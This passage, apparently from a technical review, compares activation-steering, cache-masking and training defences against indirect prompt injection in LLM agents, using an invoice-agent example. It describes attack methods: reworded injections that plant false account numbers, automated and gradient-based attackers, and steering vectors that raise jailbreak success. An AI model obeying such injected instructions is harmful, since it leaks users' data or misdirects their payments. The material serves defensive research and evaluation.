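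In all these tests, an attack counted as successful if the model responded to a planted question or request instead of the user. The models called no tools. Wang and colleagues also applied the mask while the model was reading, so everything it computed afterwards came from a masked cache. For the invoice agent, the mask would have to be in place when the mail tool returned the three emails. Masking the emails at step five would leave the plan unchanged, along with all the states the model had computed from the unmasked text.

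### A retest on agents

Wang and colleagues published no code, so Russinovich (2026) reimplemented CachePrune in *CounterSteer* to compare it with a rival defence based on activation steering. Russinovich proposed the rival defence and so had less reason than Wang and colleagues to make CachePrune perform well. However, Russinovich fitted both defences on the same data and first checked the reimplementation in a setting like the original one, where it cut successful attacks on Llama 3 8B from 51 in 100 to 1 in 100.

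The retest then used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on 180 attacked cases from AgentDojo. CachePrune reduced the attack success rate from 48.3% to 21.6%, so the defence clearly works on agents too, although more than one attack in five still succeeded. With the mask on, the agent's benign utility was 88.7% of its undefended level, a loss that the original question-answering tests had not shown.

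Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they act, which also breaks one of the method's assumptions. gpt-oss-20b started its thoughts with the same token whether or not it went on to obey the injected instruction. L is zero at that token, so the published scores would all be zero. In the examples used to fit the mask, the poisoned and clean responses first diverged 4 to 36 tokens into the reasoning. Someone using CachePrune with a reasoning model has to choose where to measure the difference, and that choice could affect how well the mask works.

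Wang and colleagues had tested an adaptive attack themselves, adding ten tokens optimised to make the model follow the injection. These tokens raised the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B to 97.9% with no defence, but the rate was 7.7% with CachePrune. On the other two models, the tokens barely helped the attacker even without a defence, so those results are little evidence of how well CachePrune resists adaptive attacks.

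Russinovich instead tested CachePrune against ordinary rewordings of the injected text. The attacker tried to put its own value, such as an account number, into a tool call that the user had asked for. Each of 18 samples was tested with 24 versions of the injected text, which had different tones and levels of claimed authority. At least one version worked on 17 of the 18 samples with CachePrune and on all 18 without a defence. CachePrune lowered the success rate per attempt only from 70.8% to 60.4%. This kind of attack is hard to stop by editing internal states, and Russinovich's own defence failed on 13 of the 18 samples.

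An automated attacker that rewrote its injections over six rounds, testing each version on the defended agent, also partly overcame CachePrune. Its success rate against gpt-oss-20b was 67.3% without a defence and 30.5% with CachePrune. Against Qwen3-30B, another reasoning model, CachePrune reduced the rate only from 73.0% to 55.8%.

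## Can steering make a model ignore an instruction it can still read?

CachePrune leaves the attacker's line readable but is meant to stop the model from treating it as a command. In activation steering, the operator pursues the same goal by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream, or subtracting one from it, while the model computes.

Steering an agent to ignore an instruction leaves the instruction in its working memory. Suppose the user of the invoice agent asks, after the edit, what the third email said. If the operator had erased the line about the client list, the agent could not mention it, but a steered agent could quote the line and still not act on it. Steering therefore can't meet the condition for functional removal on every request, even when it blocks the attack completely. Its advantages are that nobody has to find the injected span and the agent keeps any useful facts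 beside it. But the instruction can regain its influence if the operator turns the steering off or passes the conversation to a model without it.

### Finding a direction that controls obedience

Russinovich built CounterSteer on the hypothesis that obeying an injection changes the residual stream along a direction that an operator can measure and subtract. The direction differs between models, so the operator has to search for it in each one.

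The search for a steering direction starts with pairs of episodes that are alike except that the model follows the embedded instruction in one and resists it in the other. To produce them, Russinovich varied how much authority each injection claimed, from a bare request to an order to override earlier instructions. The injections also varied in voice, in the action they requested and in whether the surrounding text told the agent to follow the document. For each episode, a program averages the residual stream over the tokens of the injected span. It then subtracts the average of all episodes with the same source material, requested action and grant of authority, so that the direction doesn't just reflect the email's topic.

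At each layer, the candidate direction is the difference in means:

d = μ_followed − μ_resisted.

The vector d̂ is d scaled to length one. If the obeyed injections averaged (0.5, 2.0) and the resisted ones (0.5, 0.8), d would be the difference, (0, 1.2), and d̂ would be (0, 1). The first number in d is 0 because both groups have the same average there.

Steering along a direction that separates the two groups may not change what the model does. One of Russinovich's candidate directions separated attacks well, but the attack success rate was 29.9% with steering and 30.3% without it. In an earlier study, *Who is In Charge?* (2025), Zeng wanted a vector that would make models put the system prompt above the user, but the vector strengthened whichever instruction the model already seemed more likely to follow. Even random vectors made the models more compliant.

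CounterSteer therefore includes a causal test on attacked episodes that were not used to fit the direction. Subtracting the direction must make the model obey injections less often, and adding it must do the opposite. In both cases the agent must keep calling tools as usual, because an agent that stopped acting would also look safe. Adding the direction raised attack success from 13.5% to 55.8% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 62% to 83% on GLM-4.5-Air. Attack success also rose on gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. Gemma-4-31B obeyed every injection in its test even without steering, so only subtraction could show an effect. In Russinovich's controls, matched random vectors never raised attack success.

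### Subtracting it from every tool result

While the model reads a tool result, CounterSteer replaces the vector h at each of its tokens with

h′ = ‖h‖ × (h − ασd̂) / ‖h − ασd̂‖.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the fitting data along d̂, α is the dose, and the bars denote a vector's length. Dividing by the new length and multiplying by the old one restores the vector's original length, so steering changes only its direction.

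For example, let h be (3, 4), with d̂ = (0, 1) and ασ = 2. The subtraction gives (3, 2), which has a length of about 3.6. Scaling it back to the original length of 5 gives roughly (4.2, 2.8). The part along d̂ has fallen from 4 to 2.8, but the other part has grown from 3 to 4.2, so the edit also changes information unrelated to obedience.

Steering edits vectors at only three layers, and only during prefill. In the layers above, the model computes keys and values from the edited vectors and caches them, so later tokens attend to the steered version of the email without further editing. The operator needs to know where each tool result starts and ends, but the method uses no detector to decide which results are suspicious. In one timing test, prefill took 0.181 seconds with steering and 0.182 without.

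The steering vector depends on the model. On gpt-oss-20b, it combines the obedience direction with a second direction that separates user text from tool text. Steering along the second direction alone changes how often attacks succeed on that model but not on Qwen3-30B.

CounterSteer, like CachePrune's mask, would have to be on when the mail tool returns the emails. If the operator switched it on at step five and had the server reprocess everything, it still wouldn't edit the agent's own plan, because it steers only tool results.

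### Results on five models

Russinovich tested CounterSteer on a fixed set of 180 AgentDojo episodes. The last column shows the model's performance on unattacked tasks with steering on, as a share of its performance without steering.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, steered | Benign utility kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
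| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

The 94.4% figure for gpt-oss-20b comes from a regrading that ignored unusual dashes and spaces in the model's answers. AgentDojo's original grading gave 85.2%. The Llama result is weak evidence about utility because that model could complete only about a quarter of the tasks to begin with.

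On gpt-oss-20b, the only attacks that succeeded with steering were in tasks where the user tells the agent to follow instructions in the retrieved content. These tasks account for 36 of the 180 episodes. Of the remaining episodes, 141 could be scored, and attacks succeeded in none of them with steering, compared with 39% without it. Russinovich treats the successful attacks as outside CounterSteer's scope because the agent is doing what the user authorised. An attacker who knows that people give agents such tasks would still benefit.

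Steering reduces performance more on some other tasks. On AgentDyn, a harder set of agent tasks, GLM-4.5-Air kept only 78.8% of its benign utility. Russinovich also placed standard test questions inside tool results and gave them to gpt-oss-20b. Its score did not change on grade-school mathematics, but fell by 10.8 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 15.2 on following instructions about format. The last drop may partly be an intended effect of the edit, since those instructions were in steered text.

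Steering also made summaries worse. A language model judged only 38.5% of gpt-oss-20b's steered summaries of clean web pages equivalent to the ones it wrote without steering. Much of that gap is ordinary variation between runs, because a second run without steering matched the first only 46.2% of the time. Across four such tests, steering scored 7 to 9 points below the rerun, and a reading of individual summaries confirmed that some had lost facts. The invoice agent, for example, might leave the new meeting time out of its summary of the morning's emails.

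These side effects would be hard to avoid by choosing a better direction. Two random vectors of the same size reduced benign utility more than the fitted vector did, which suggests that much of the damage comes simply from disturbing the residual stream that strongly. Weaker steering does less damage, but on gpt-oss-20b no strength that clearly reduced attacks kept more than 95% of benign utility.

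### Attackers who know the defence

AutoDojo, the automated attacker that partly overcame CachePrune, did worse against CounterSteer. Steering cut its success rate to 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b and 18.8% on Qwen3-30B, about a quarter of the undefended level. But on Llama 3.1 8B, steering lowered the rate only from 37.7% to 30.7%, and CachePrune did better, at 25.2%.

Most of the successful attacks on the steered gpt-oss-20b came from AutoDojo's four starting texts, which alone reached a 14.7% success rate. Six rounds of rewriting added 2.8 points. Attacks succeeded most often on banking tasks, at 45.8%. The successful text there was a false line in a bill, which contains no instruction for the steering to suppress.

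Russinovich also gave an attacker the exact vector and dose. A search procedure called GCG used the steered model's gradients to choose a string of tokens to add to the injection. This attack succeeded in 2 of 52 episodes. In another test, the attacker had to rebuild the vector from the published recipe. The rebuilt vector was almost identical to the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.974 to 0.977, but none of the 12 attacks built with it worked.

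The gradient tests are weaker evidence than they look, because the search only added text after the instruction and never reworded it. When Russinovich used the same kind of search on altered tool arguments, where rewording often defeats CounterSteer, the search did no better than the plain injection. The search can therefore fail even where CounterSteer is vulnerable. Russinovich did not test text optimised to contain little of the steered direction.

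Another test replayed 2,018 texts that had succeeded in LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people attacked email agents. None worked on the steered gpt-oss-20b in 2,052 episodes. Without steering, 128 worked, so most of the texts would have failed on this model anyway.

### When the attacker changes one argument

An attacker can alter a tool call the user asked for instead of making the agent call a new tool. For example, a false account number in the third email could redirect the payment the user requested. Russinovich calls this parameter manipulation.

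CounterSteer stopped most fixed attacks of this kind. For injections in web pages, it reduced the success rate from 80.8% to 1.9% on GLM-4.5-Air and from 96.2% to 3.8% on Gemma-4-31B. Rewording the injections was more effective. With CounterSteer, the rewording attack that Russinovich also ran on CachePrune succeeded at least once on 13 of the 18 samples and in 30.3% of all attempts, half the rate with CachePrune. When the goal was to trigger a different tool call, the attack succeeded at least once on only 3 of 18 samples and in fewer than 1% of attempts.

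Some of the most effective wordings were bland corrections that claimed no authority, and they worked as well as the best attempts to imitate a trusted role. CounterSteer's direction came from injections that differed in how much authority they claimed, so it works best against such claims. Steering reduced the success of authoritative injections by 65% to 79%, but that of bare instructions by only 34%. CounterSteer would edit the invoice agent's note when the agent reads it next week, because the note arrives as a tool result. But steering may work less well on it, since the note states the attacker's demand as a plain rule about payments.

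To find out where the decision happens, Russinovich trained linear probes to predict whether the model would adopt the attacker's value.

| Where the probe reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Injected span | 0.527 |
| Later parts of the prompt | 0.447–0.526 |
| The argument, as the model writes it | 0.824–0.903 |

Guessing gives 0.5, so these probes could not detect the decision anywhere in the prompt, though a different kind of probe might have. Judging by the model's written reasoning, the decision may appear so late because the model first quotes the injected sentence in its thoughts and then adopts the value, typically about 1,300 characters into its response. The instruction then reaches the tool call through text the model has just written, which is the written-text route within a single turn, and CounterSteer edits the email but not the quotation.

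Steering the model while it writes the argument did not fix this. At the largest dose that left the agent working, 4 of 65 attacks succeeded, compared with 5 of 65 without the extra edit. The rewording attack defeated 11 of the 18 samples, down from 13. Russinovich suggests that the model's choice is already fixed by then, and that the probe detects the result of that choice.

The same weakness could affect an injection that the agent passes on through its plan or notes. Russinovich tried to test such relayed attacks, but across turns they failed in all 18 samples even without a defence. A test within a single turn was too small to be conclusive. The model repeated the injected text in 7 of 24 cases without steering and never with it. It is not yet known whether CounterSteer can protect an agent that has already written the instruction into its plan.

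### Training resisted altered arguments better

SecAlign, a method from 2025, changes the model's weights instead of its activations. Given pairs of responses to an injected prompt, the model is trained to prefer the one that answers the user over the one that follows the injection. Russinovich trained gpt-oss-20b this way and ran the rewording attack on it. The table also includes spotlighting, which puts markers around tool results and tells the model not to obey anything between them.

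| Defence on gpt-oss-20b | Samples defeated, of 18 | Success per attempt | AutoDojo success | Benign utility kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 70.8% | 67.3% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 18 | 59.5% | 58.5% | 92.5% |
| CounterSteer | 13 | 30.3% | 17.5% | 90.6% |
| SecAlign | 1 | 0.2% | 16.0% | 90.4% |

CounterSteer's utility figure is lower here than in the five-model table because it comes from a separate set of runs. SecAlign's one failure is doubtful because the model quoted the poisoned text in an email the user had asked for but did not adopt it in its reasoning.

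SecAlign was trained on the same types of wording used in the test, so the test doesn't show how it would handle new ones. But CounterSteer's direction was fitted to much the same range of wordings, and it was less resistant to them. The two were almost equal against AutoDojo. Attacks that put false data in bank documents succeeded against SecAlign 47% of the time, much as they did against CounterSteer.

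Training may make the model worse at ordinary work, and how much worse depends on the type of input. *ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a study of injections in images, video and audio, used SecAlign's method as a comparison. On inputs without injections, training lowered accuracy on questions about images from 49.6% to 40.7% but barely changed accuracy on video. An operator also has to train and serve a new version of the model, and can't switch the defence off for a single tool result.

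### Edits that wait for an alarm

CounterSteer disturbs every tool result, including the large majority that contain no attack. Several other methods first use a probe to decide whether to act.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ICON*, look for a model that concentrates too hard on a few tokens. As the model writes each token of its response, they measure how widely its attention is spread over the N tokens of context:

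E = −(1 / log N) Σ_j a_j log a_j,

where a_j is the attention paid to token j. E is 1 when attention is spread evenly and 0 when a single token receives all of it. A small neural network reads the lowest value, the average and the variation of E for each attention head in selected layers. If it raises an alarm, ICON shrinks the largest attention weights in the suspicious heads, which leaves more attention for the remaining text. The detector uses measurements from the whole response, so the model has to write something before ICON can judge it.

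On Qwen3-8B, ICON reduced the average attack success rate from 32.7% to 0.4%. Under attack, the agent completed 53.8% of the user's tasks with ICON and 43.1% without a defence, compared with 69.8% when it wasn't attacked. Repeating the user's request instead raised completion under attack to 51.0%, but 16.8% of attacks still succeeded. The main results don't include ICON's effect on unattacked tasks. ICON could interfere with these because it reduces the highest attention weights wherever they fall, and ordinary work such as copying an account number from an invoice also requires attention to a few particular tokens.

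ARGUS steers activations, as CounterSteer does, but does so while the model writes its response. One probe checks for an injection in the early layers. If it fires, the system steers the middle layers at every generated token, with a strength that depends on how close the model seems to be to obeying. A second probe gives the score w·a + b, which is positive when the activation a looks like obedience to the attacker. After the first token, which gets a fixed dose, the strength is

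α = max(0, (w·a + b + τ) / ‖w‖²),

where τ is a safety margin. If the score is 3, τ is 1 and ‖w‖² is 4, then α is 1, and subtracting w once brings the score to −1. If the score is already below −τ, the formula gives zero and the token is left alone. A final probe checks the finished response and replaces it with a refusal if the model still seems to be following the attacker.

In ARGUS's tests, the models answered questions about a picture, a clip or a recording and did not use tools. With ARGUS, the rate at which they correctly carried out instructions injected through images fell from 25.1% to 0.1%, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. Without the final check, 4.3% of the attacks still worked. The detector was almost perfect, but every test attack told the model to ignore its instructions and print random strings, which is much easier to spot than a correction to an account number.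 The attacker also knew nothing about the defence.

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes AGRI, which uses hidden states only for detection. Before each of the agent's turns, a linear probe estimates the probability that the latest tool result contains an injection. If the estimate exceeds 0.5, the system inserts a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning for that turn and the next three. The model then continues from the warning as though it had written it.

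Dong and colleagues chose this approach because models often fail to act on information in their hidden states. An adaptive attacker could rewrite injections until Qwen3-8B followed them, but the probe still detected them with an AUROC of 0.999. In the flagged turns the team examined, the model's reasoning often didn't mention the risk, and sometimes the model went ahead even though its reasoning did mention it.

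However, the probe learns to fire when the most recent tool result contains an injection. The warnings last three turns, so an instruction that takes effect much later, after several harmless tool results, could still be in the context after the warnings have stopped.

V-Steer, which Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, introduced, has no probe but adapts its edit to each prompt. The operator marks a privileged piece of text, such as the system prompt, and a conflicting piece with less authority. For every attention head, V-Steer calculates how much each piece raises the score of the word the model is about to produce. Token t contributes

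c_t = a_t (r · W_O v_t),

where a_t is the attention it receives, v_t is its value, W_O is the matrix that turns the head's output into an addition to the residual stream, and r is the vector for the predicted word. If the less privileged text contributes more in total, V-Steer multiplies its cached values in that head by 0.25 and those of the privileged text by 3.5. The keys don't change, so the model pays the same attention to both texts at first but receives a weaker signal from one of them.

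In a test of simple conflicts, such as a system prompt that asks for English and a user who asks for French, Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt 6.8% of the time without V-Steer and 83.5% with it. Editing every attention head gave almost the same accuracy but made the model repeat itself about 14 times as often. The main tests involved conflicts within a single prompt, not agents working through a task.

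V-Steer would be awkward to use on the invoice agent. Someone would have to find the attacker's line before marking it, and marking all three emails instead would also weaken the invoice's influence on the model. When Zeng and colleagues applied the method to whole messages, Llama's score on a broad knowledge test fell by 8.5 points. The method also relies on the first word of the response. In a reasoning model such as gpt-oss-20b, that word might have nothing to do with the conflict, as CachePrune's retest showed.

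### Always-on or gated?

Dong and colleagues made the most direct comparison, because they tested AGRI's warning both at every turn and only after an alarm. Each cell shows attack success, then the share of unattacked tasks completed.

| Model | No defence | Warning at every turn | Warning after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% / 65.6% | 3.6% / 54.3% | 2.9% / 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% / 50.7% | 2.3% / 29.2% | 3.2% / 50.0% |
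| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% / 93.8% | 2.7% / 82.6% | 3.0% / 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% / 92.4% | 0.0% / 82.4% | 0.0% / 89.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44.0% / 70.6% | 7.0% / 56.0% | 7.0% / 66.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% / 91.4% | 0.0% / 91.1% | 0.0% / 91.8% |

The gate preserved nearly all the protection and recovered much of the lost utility. On four of the six models, utility still fell short of the undefended level, which would happen if the probe sometimes fired on clean text. Dong and colleagues trained the probe only on attacked runs, the same practice that led Kale and Vishwanath's standard probes to flag most clean twins. Dong and colleagues also chose each probe's layer by its performance on held-out data from the same banking and travel environments where they tested the defence, so the gate might do somewhat worse elsewhere.

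False alarms do less harm here than when an alarm leads to deletion. If a gate fired on everything, it would do no more harm than an always-on edit. A missed attack is worse because it reaches the model with no defence. When Wang and colleagues moved ICON to a benchmark it had not been trained for, its detector caught 98.0% of attacks on Qwen3-8B in AgentDojo but only 80.1% in another benchmark, InjecAgent. If a third of the missed attacks in InjecAgent succeeded, the overall success rate would be at least 6.6%, however well ICON handled the attacks it detected.

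An always-on edit can't miss an attack in this way, but its fixed strength can still be too low, as the bland corrections showed. It also affects tasks that aren't under attack. Suppose gpt-oss-20b handles 1,000 tasks and 10 of them are under attack. At the rates in the five-model table, CounterSteer would prevent about four successful attacks and cause about 54 ordinary tasks to fail. A company might accept that if each attack could leak its client list, but probably not if the agent only sorts newsletters.

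Gating a defence doesn't always reduce the loss of benign utility, because the loss also depends on what happens after the alarm. In Dong and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-20b lost about 5% of its benign utility with gated AGRI, roughly what Russinovich measured for CounterSteer with no gate. When Russinovich rebuilt AGRI and ran it on the same model, the loss was 22%, partly because the warnings made the agent read the same material again and lengthened its context about tenfold. On Qwen3-30B, the rebuilt AGRI caused no loss.

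The rebuilt version also provides the only comparison of AGRI and CounterSteer under the same adaptive attacker, AutoDojo. On gpt-oss-20b, AutoDojo succeeded 14.3% of the time against AGRI and 17.5% against CounterSteer. On Qwen3-30B, it succeeded 41.1% against AGRI and 18.8% against CounterSteer. In many of AGRI's failures, the probe fired and the warning appeared in the model's reasoning, but the model still carried out the attack.

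## When do activation edits fail, and what else do they change?

CounterSteer edits every token of every tool result at three layers. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested edits of this kind while varying the layer, token position, episode length and source of the injected text. Most of their tests used Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 28 layers. An edit that stopped most attacks in one setting often did almost nothing in another.

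### Reading a signal and changing an action

The researchers first tested whether the model's internal states distinguish instructions from data. For example, "Calculate 24 plus 76" is an instruction when it follows "Execute this request:" but data when it follows "Summarize this note:". They wrote 1,440 such prompts, put the command in quotation marks in half of them, and trained linear probes on the residual stream at the last token before the reply. In the hardest test, they reversed the link between quotation marks and role, so a probe that had only learned to spot quotation marks would fail. The probes still reached an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen and 0.918 on Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.508.

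A probe only reads a state. To find out whether the state affects what the model does, researchers use patching. They run the model on two prompts, copy a state from one run (the donor) into the same place in the other, and let the second run continue. Yu and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts in which one user asked about the weather and the other wanted a sum, and the model had to name the right tool. They copied only the part of the state that lies along d, the direction of length one that points from data to instructions:

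h′ = h + d dᵀ(h_donor − h).

If d is (0, 1), h is (3, 4) and the donor's state is (1, 9), copying the donor's component along d into h gives a patched state of (3, 9). The comparison was to copy everything except that component, which would give (1, 4).

| Layer | Tool choice flips, patch along d | Tool choice flips, patch of everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 82% | 4% |
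| 20 | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 98% | 7% |

A probe can distinguish instructions from data much earlier than layer 18. In an easier test with other prompts, a probe separated them perfectly at layer 4. An operator who chose a layer for its good probe score could therefore edit one where the edit has no effect on the agent's action.

The patching result doesn't show that the model uses this signal to decide whom to obey. Both prompts in each pair are real instructions, and they differ in the tool they call for. If a patch along d changes the tool, then d probably carries more than the role of the text in those layers. Tests on actual attacks point the same way. For these, the researchers used an edit that needs no donor:

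h ← h − λ max(0, h·d − μ) d.

Here μ is the average of h·d on harmless prompts and λ is the strength. The edit doesn't change states where h·d is below μ. On 240 attacked AgentDojo episodes in Slack, subtracting the instruction-or-data direction lowered the attack success rate only from 34.6% to 33.8%, about as much as subtracting a random direction did. Subtracting a direction fitted to the difference between agents that obeyed an injection and agents that resisted one lowered the rate to 21.2%. CounterSteer uses the same kind of contrast.

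### Where the edit has to go

Yu and colleagues then tested one edit at different token positions, using the same 96 AgentDojo episodes for each position. They applied the edit at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 22 in Llama. The starting rates differ from those in the Slack test because the episodes are different.

| Position of the edit | Attack success, Qwen-2.5-7B | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
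| No edit | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Last token before the action | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Injected span | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| Random token of the context | 83.3% | 82.3% |

The result for random tokens shows that not every disturbance of this size would stop the attack. Benign utility with the edit was 95.8% on Qwen and 94.8% on Llama. Probes were most accurate at the last token before the action, but editing the injected span worked slightly better than editing that token, so the best place to read again differed from the best place to edit.

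An operator could edit the invoice agent's activations at step five, on the last token before its next call, without having to find the attacker's line. But that line and nearly all the cached states it influenced would remain, so the operator would have to repeat the edit before every later action.

### Longer episodes

Moving the same edit four layers up changed the picture, mainly in longer episodes.

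| Edit | Episodes | Attack success, layer 20 | Attack success, layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, one step | 40 | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| One token, two steps | 12 | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| One token, three or more steps | 44 | 38.6% | 84.1% |
| One token, all lengths | 96 | 31.3% | 54.2% |
| Whole tool output, all lengths | 96 | 28.1% | 32.3% |

With the layer-24 edit, attacks in episodes of three or more steps succeeded about as often as attacks across the whole set did with no edit. Editing the entire tool output fixed most of this, and editing at both layer 20 and layer 22 lowered the attack success rate to 27.1%. CounterSteer already edits the entire tool output and multiple layers.

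The cause isn't clear, and Yu and colleagues didn't identify the components responsible. Between layers 20 and 24, the model's attention to the text that wraps the tool output rose from 0.312 to 0.445, so the model may already have drawn on the injected text again by layer 24. Three steps is also a short run for an agent. The invoice agent reaches its fifth step before the monitor raises an alarm, and some agents run for hundreds of steps.

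### A separate direction for each source

A direction fitted to attacks from one source mostly failed on attacks from another. A direction learned from attacks in synthetic tool outputs cut the success of such attacks from 85.2% to 15.4%, but had little effect on attacks in Slack or through poisoned memories. A direction learned from poisoned memories cut the success of those attacks from 62.4% to 18.5%. Directions transferred poorly even between two AgentDojo applications. One fitted to Slack attacks lowered attack success in the office workspace from 31.2% to 30.5%, while one fitted to workspace attacks lowered it to about 20%.

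The instruction-or-data signal, by contrast, is similar across sources. Removing the part of the state that identifies the source lowered the probe's AUROC only from 0.972 to 0.958. So one detector might cover email, chat and memory, but an edit may need fitting to each, since a direction that works on emails may do nothing to the invoice agent's saved note. However, CounterSteer worked across AgentDojo's applications with a single vector per model, perhaps because Russinovich averaged out the source material when fitting the vector.

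Fitting another direction takes little data, but the operator needs recorded attacks through that source. An edit fitted on 32 Slack episodes lowered attack success by 9.8 percentage points, compared with 13.4 points for one fitted on 240. With only eight episodes, the edit lowered attack success by 2.1 points and utility by 5.2 points.

Disguising a command also weakens the edit. Editing with the tool-output direction reduced the success rate of direct commands from 85.1% to 8.5%, but it reduced the rate for commands with letters swapped for digits only from 62.1% to 48.5%. Refitting the direction on disguised examples lowered the rate for disguised commands to 22.4%. A fixed direction didn't help against an adaptive attack on Llama, which succeeded 26.3% of the time without the edit and 27.4% with it. Yu and colleagues present the edit as a diagnostic tool and recommend combining it with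 other defences.

### Unreliable effects and side effects

Steering is also uneven on ordinary tasks with no attacker. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour. The vectors worked on average, but they made the desired answer less likely for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

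The vectors worked best when all the examples used to build them differed in the same direction. If half the examples differ along (1, 0) and half along (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which fits neither half well. Injections come in many forms, so a single vector for all of them could have this problem. An average attack success rate wouldn't show which emails the vector makes more dangerous.

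Adding a steering vector can also change behaviours it wasn't meant to change. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open-weight models along about 50 directions each and had another model score the answers on 67 behaviours. For each behaviour they steered, 22 to 33 of the possible side effects (33% to 50%) were statistically significant. The typical side effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, but random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points. Much of the change was along a single dimension, from short answers to elaborate ones.

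These effects are hard to predict from the steering vectors. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict these opposite effects. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of five other similarity measures explained only 23%. Ong and colleagues did better by using unsteered runs to estimate how a vector would propagate through later layers. They correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of the cases their method flagged.

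Steering can also damage behaviours that an operator doesn't measure. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) applied five steering methods to three small models. Reasoning scores moved by less than 2% on average, but scores for social behaviours, such as not flattering the user, fell by as much as 76%. Some of their vectors deliberately suppressed refusals, which a defender wouldn't do, but a company that checked only reasoning would still have missed most of the damage. Steering only when a prompt resembled the target cases reduced the side effects but didn't eliminate them.

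Stronger activation edits can reduce success on tasks with many steps. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that robots completed fewer tasks under strong, fixed steering. A controller that adjusted the steering strength based on feedback kept task success close to the unsteered level.

### Steering and refusals

The most worrying side effect is that steering can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards traits with no obvious link to refusal. When they steered Qwen 14B towards "self-awareness", the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 4% to 42%, and to 80% when they added a simple jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals). Across all the models and traits, the change in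 jailbreak success ranged from a fall of 50 percentage points to a rise of 57. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that vectors meant to improve compliance or the formatting of JSON, which many agents use for tool calls, also weakened refusals.

Researchers disagree about the mechanism. Li and colleagues blame the vectors' overlap with the direction that controls refusal. In five of their six models, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors under one type of jailbreak. Ong and colleagues found no link between the overlap and how much their models refused. Both results may hold, since the two teams used different prompts and measured different outcomes. A defender therefore can't treat a small overlap as proof of safety.

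Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tried to repair the vectors. Steering raised average jailbreak success on Qwen 7B from 24.5% to 35.0%, and removing the refusal direction from the vector lowered it only to 33.6%. They then trained a program to find a different direction r to remove:

v* = v − r rᵀ v.

The training rewards refusal of harmful requests but penalises any loss of the intended steering effect and any new refusals of harmless requests. With the corrected vector, jailbreak success fell to 15.7%, below the unsteered level. On Llama 3.1 8B, the correction reduced jailbreak success from 12.5% to 2.3%, slightly above the unsteered 1.5%.

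That is encouraging, but the experiments covered only three traits, and none was resistance to injections. A vector that makes an agent less likely to follow instructions in emails could also make it refuse more requests of all kinds, or could weaken its refusals, as the "self-awareness" vector did. The operator would have to test for both effects.

### States the model never reaches by itself

Edits can have unexpected effects partly because they can put the model into a state that no text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found such states after three common kinds of edit, including adding the difference between two average activations. Most steering vectors are differences of this kind.

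They also built a small network to show why this can matter. Its states have four numbers, and its natural states fall into two classes:

- Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

One unit in the next layer adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and fires only if the result is positive. The four natural states give 0, 0, −1 and −2, so none of them activates the unit. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first state of class B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the result is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the unit fires. The network classifies the edited state as A, as intended, but only because of this unit, which no natural state activates.

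In an extended version of the example, the same unit and a signal from the context together contribute to a third answer, C. When the signal is weak, the edited state gives A. When the signal is 0.9, the edited state gives C, although no natural state would. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. The example is artificial, and many unnatural states are harmless because later layers ignore the difference. But a defender can't check every context, and could test an edit on thousands of emails without finding the one that triggers such a change.

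Strong edits push activations far outside their normal range. In their larger AgentDojo tests, Yu and colleagues set λ to 32, which moves a state from one unit above the harmless average to 31 units below it. Benign utility on Qwen still changed by less than two percentage points, so the agent can do ordinary work in such a state. CounterSteer restores each vector's original length, but the vector can still point in an unusual direction.

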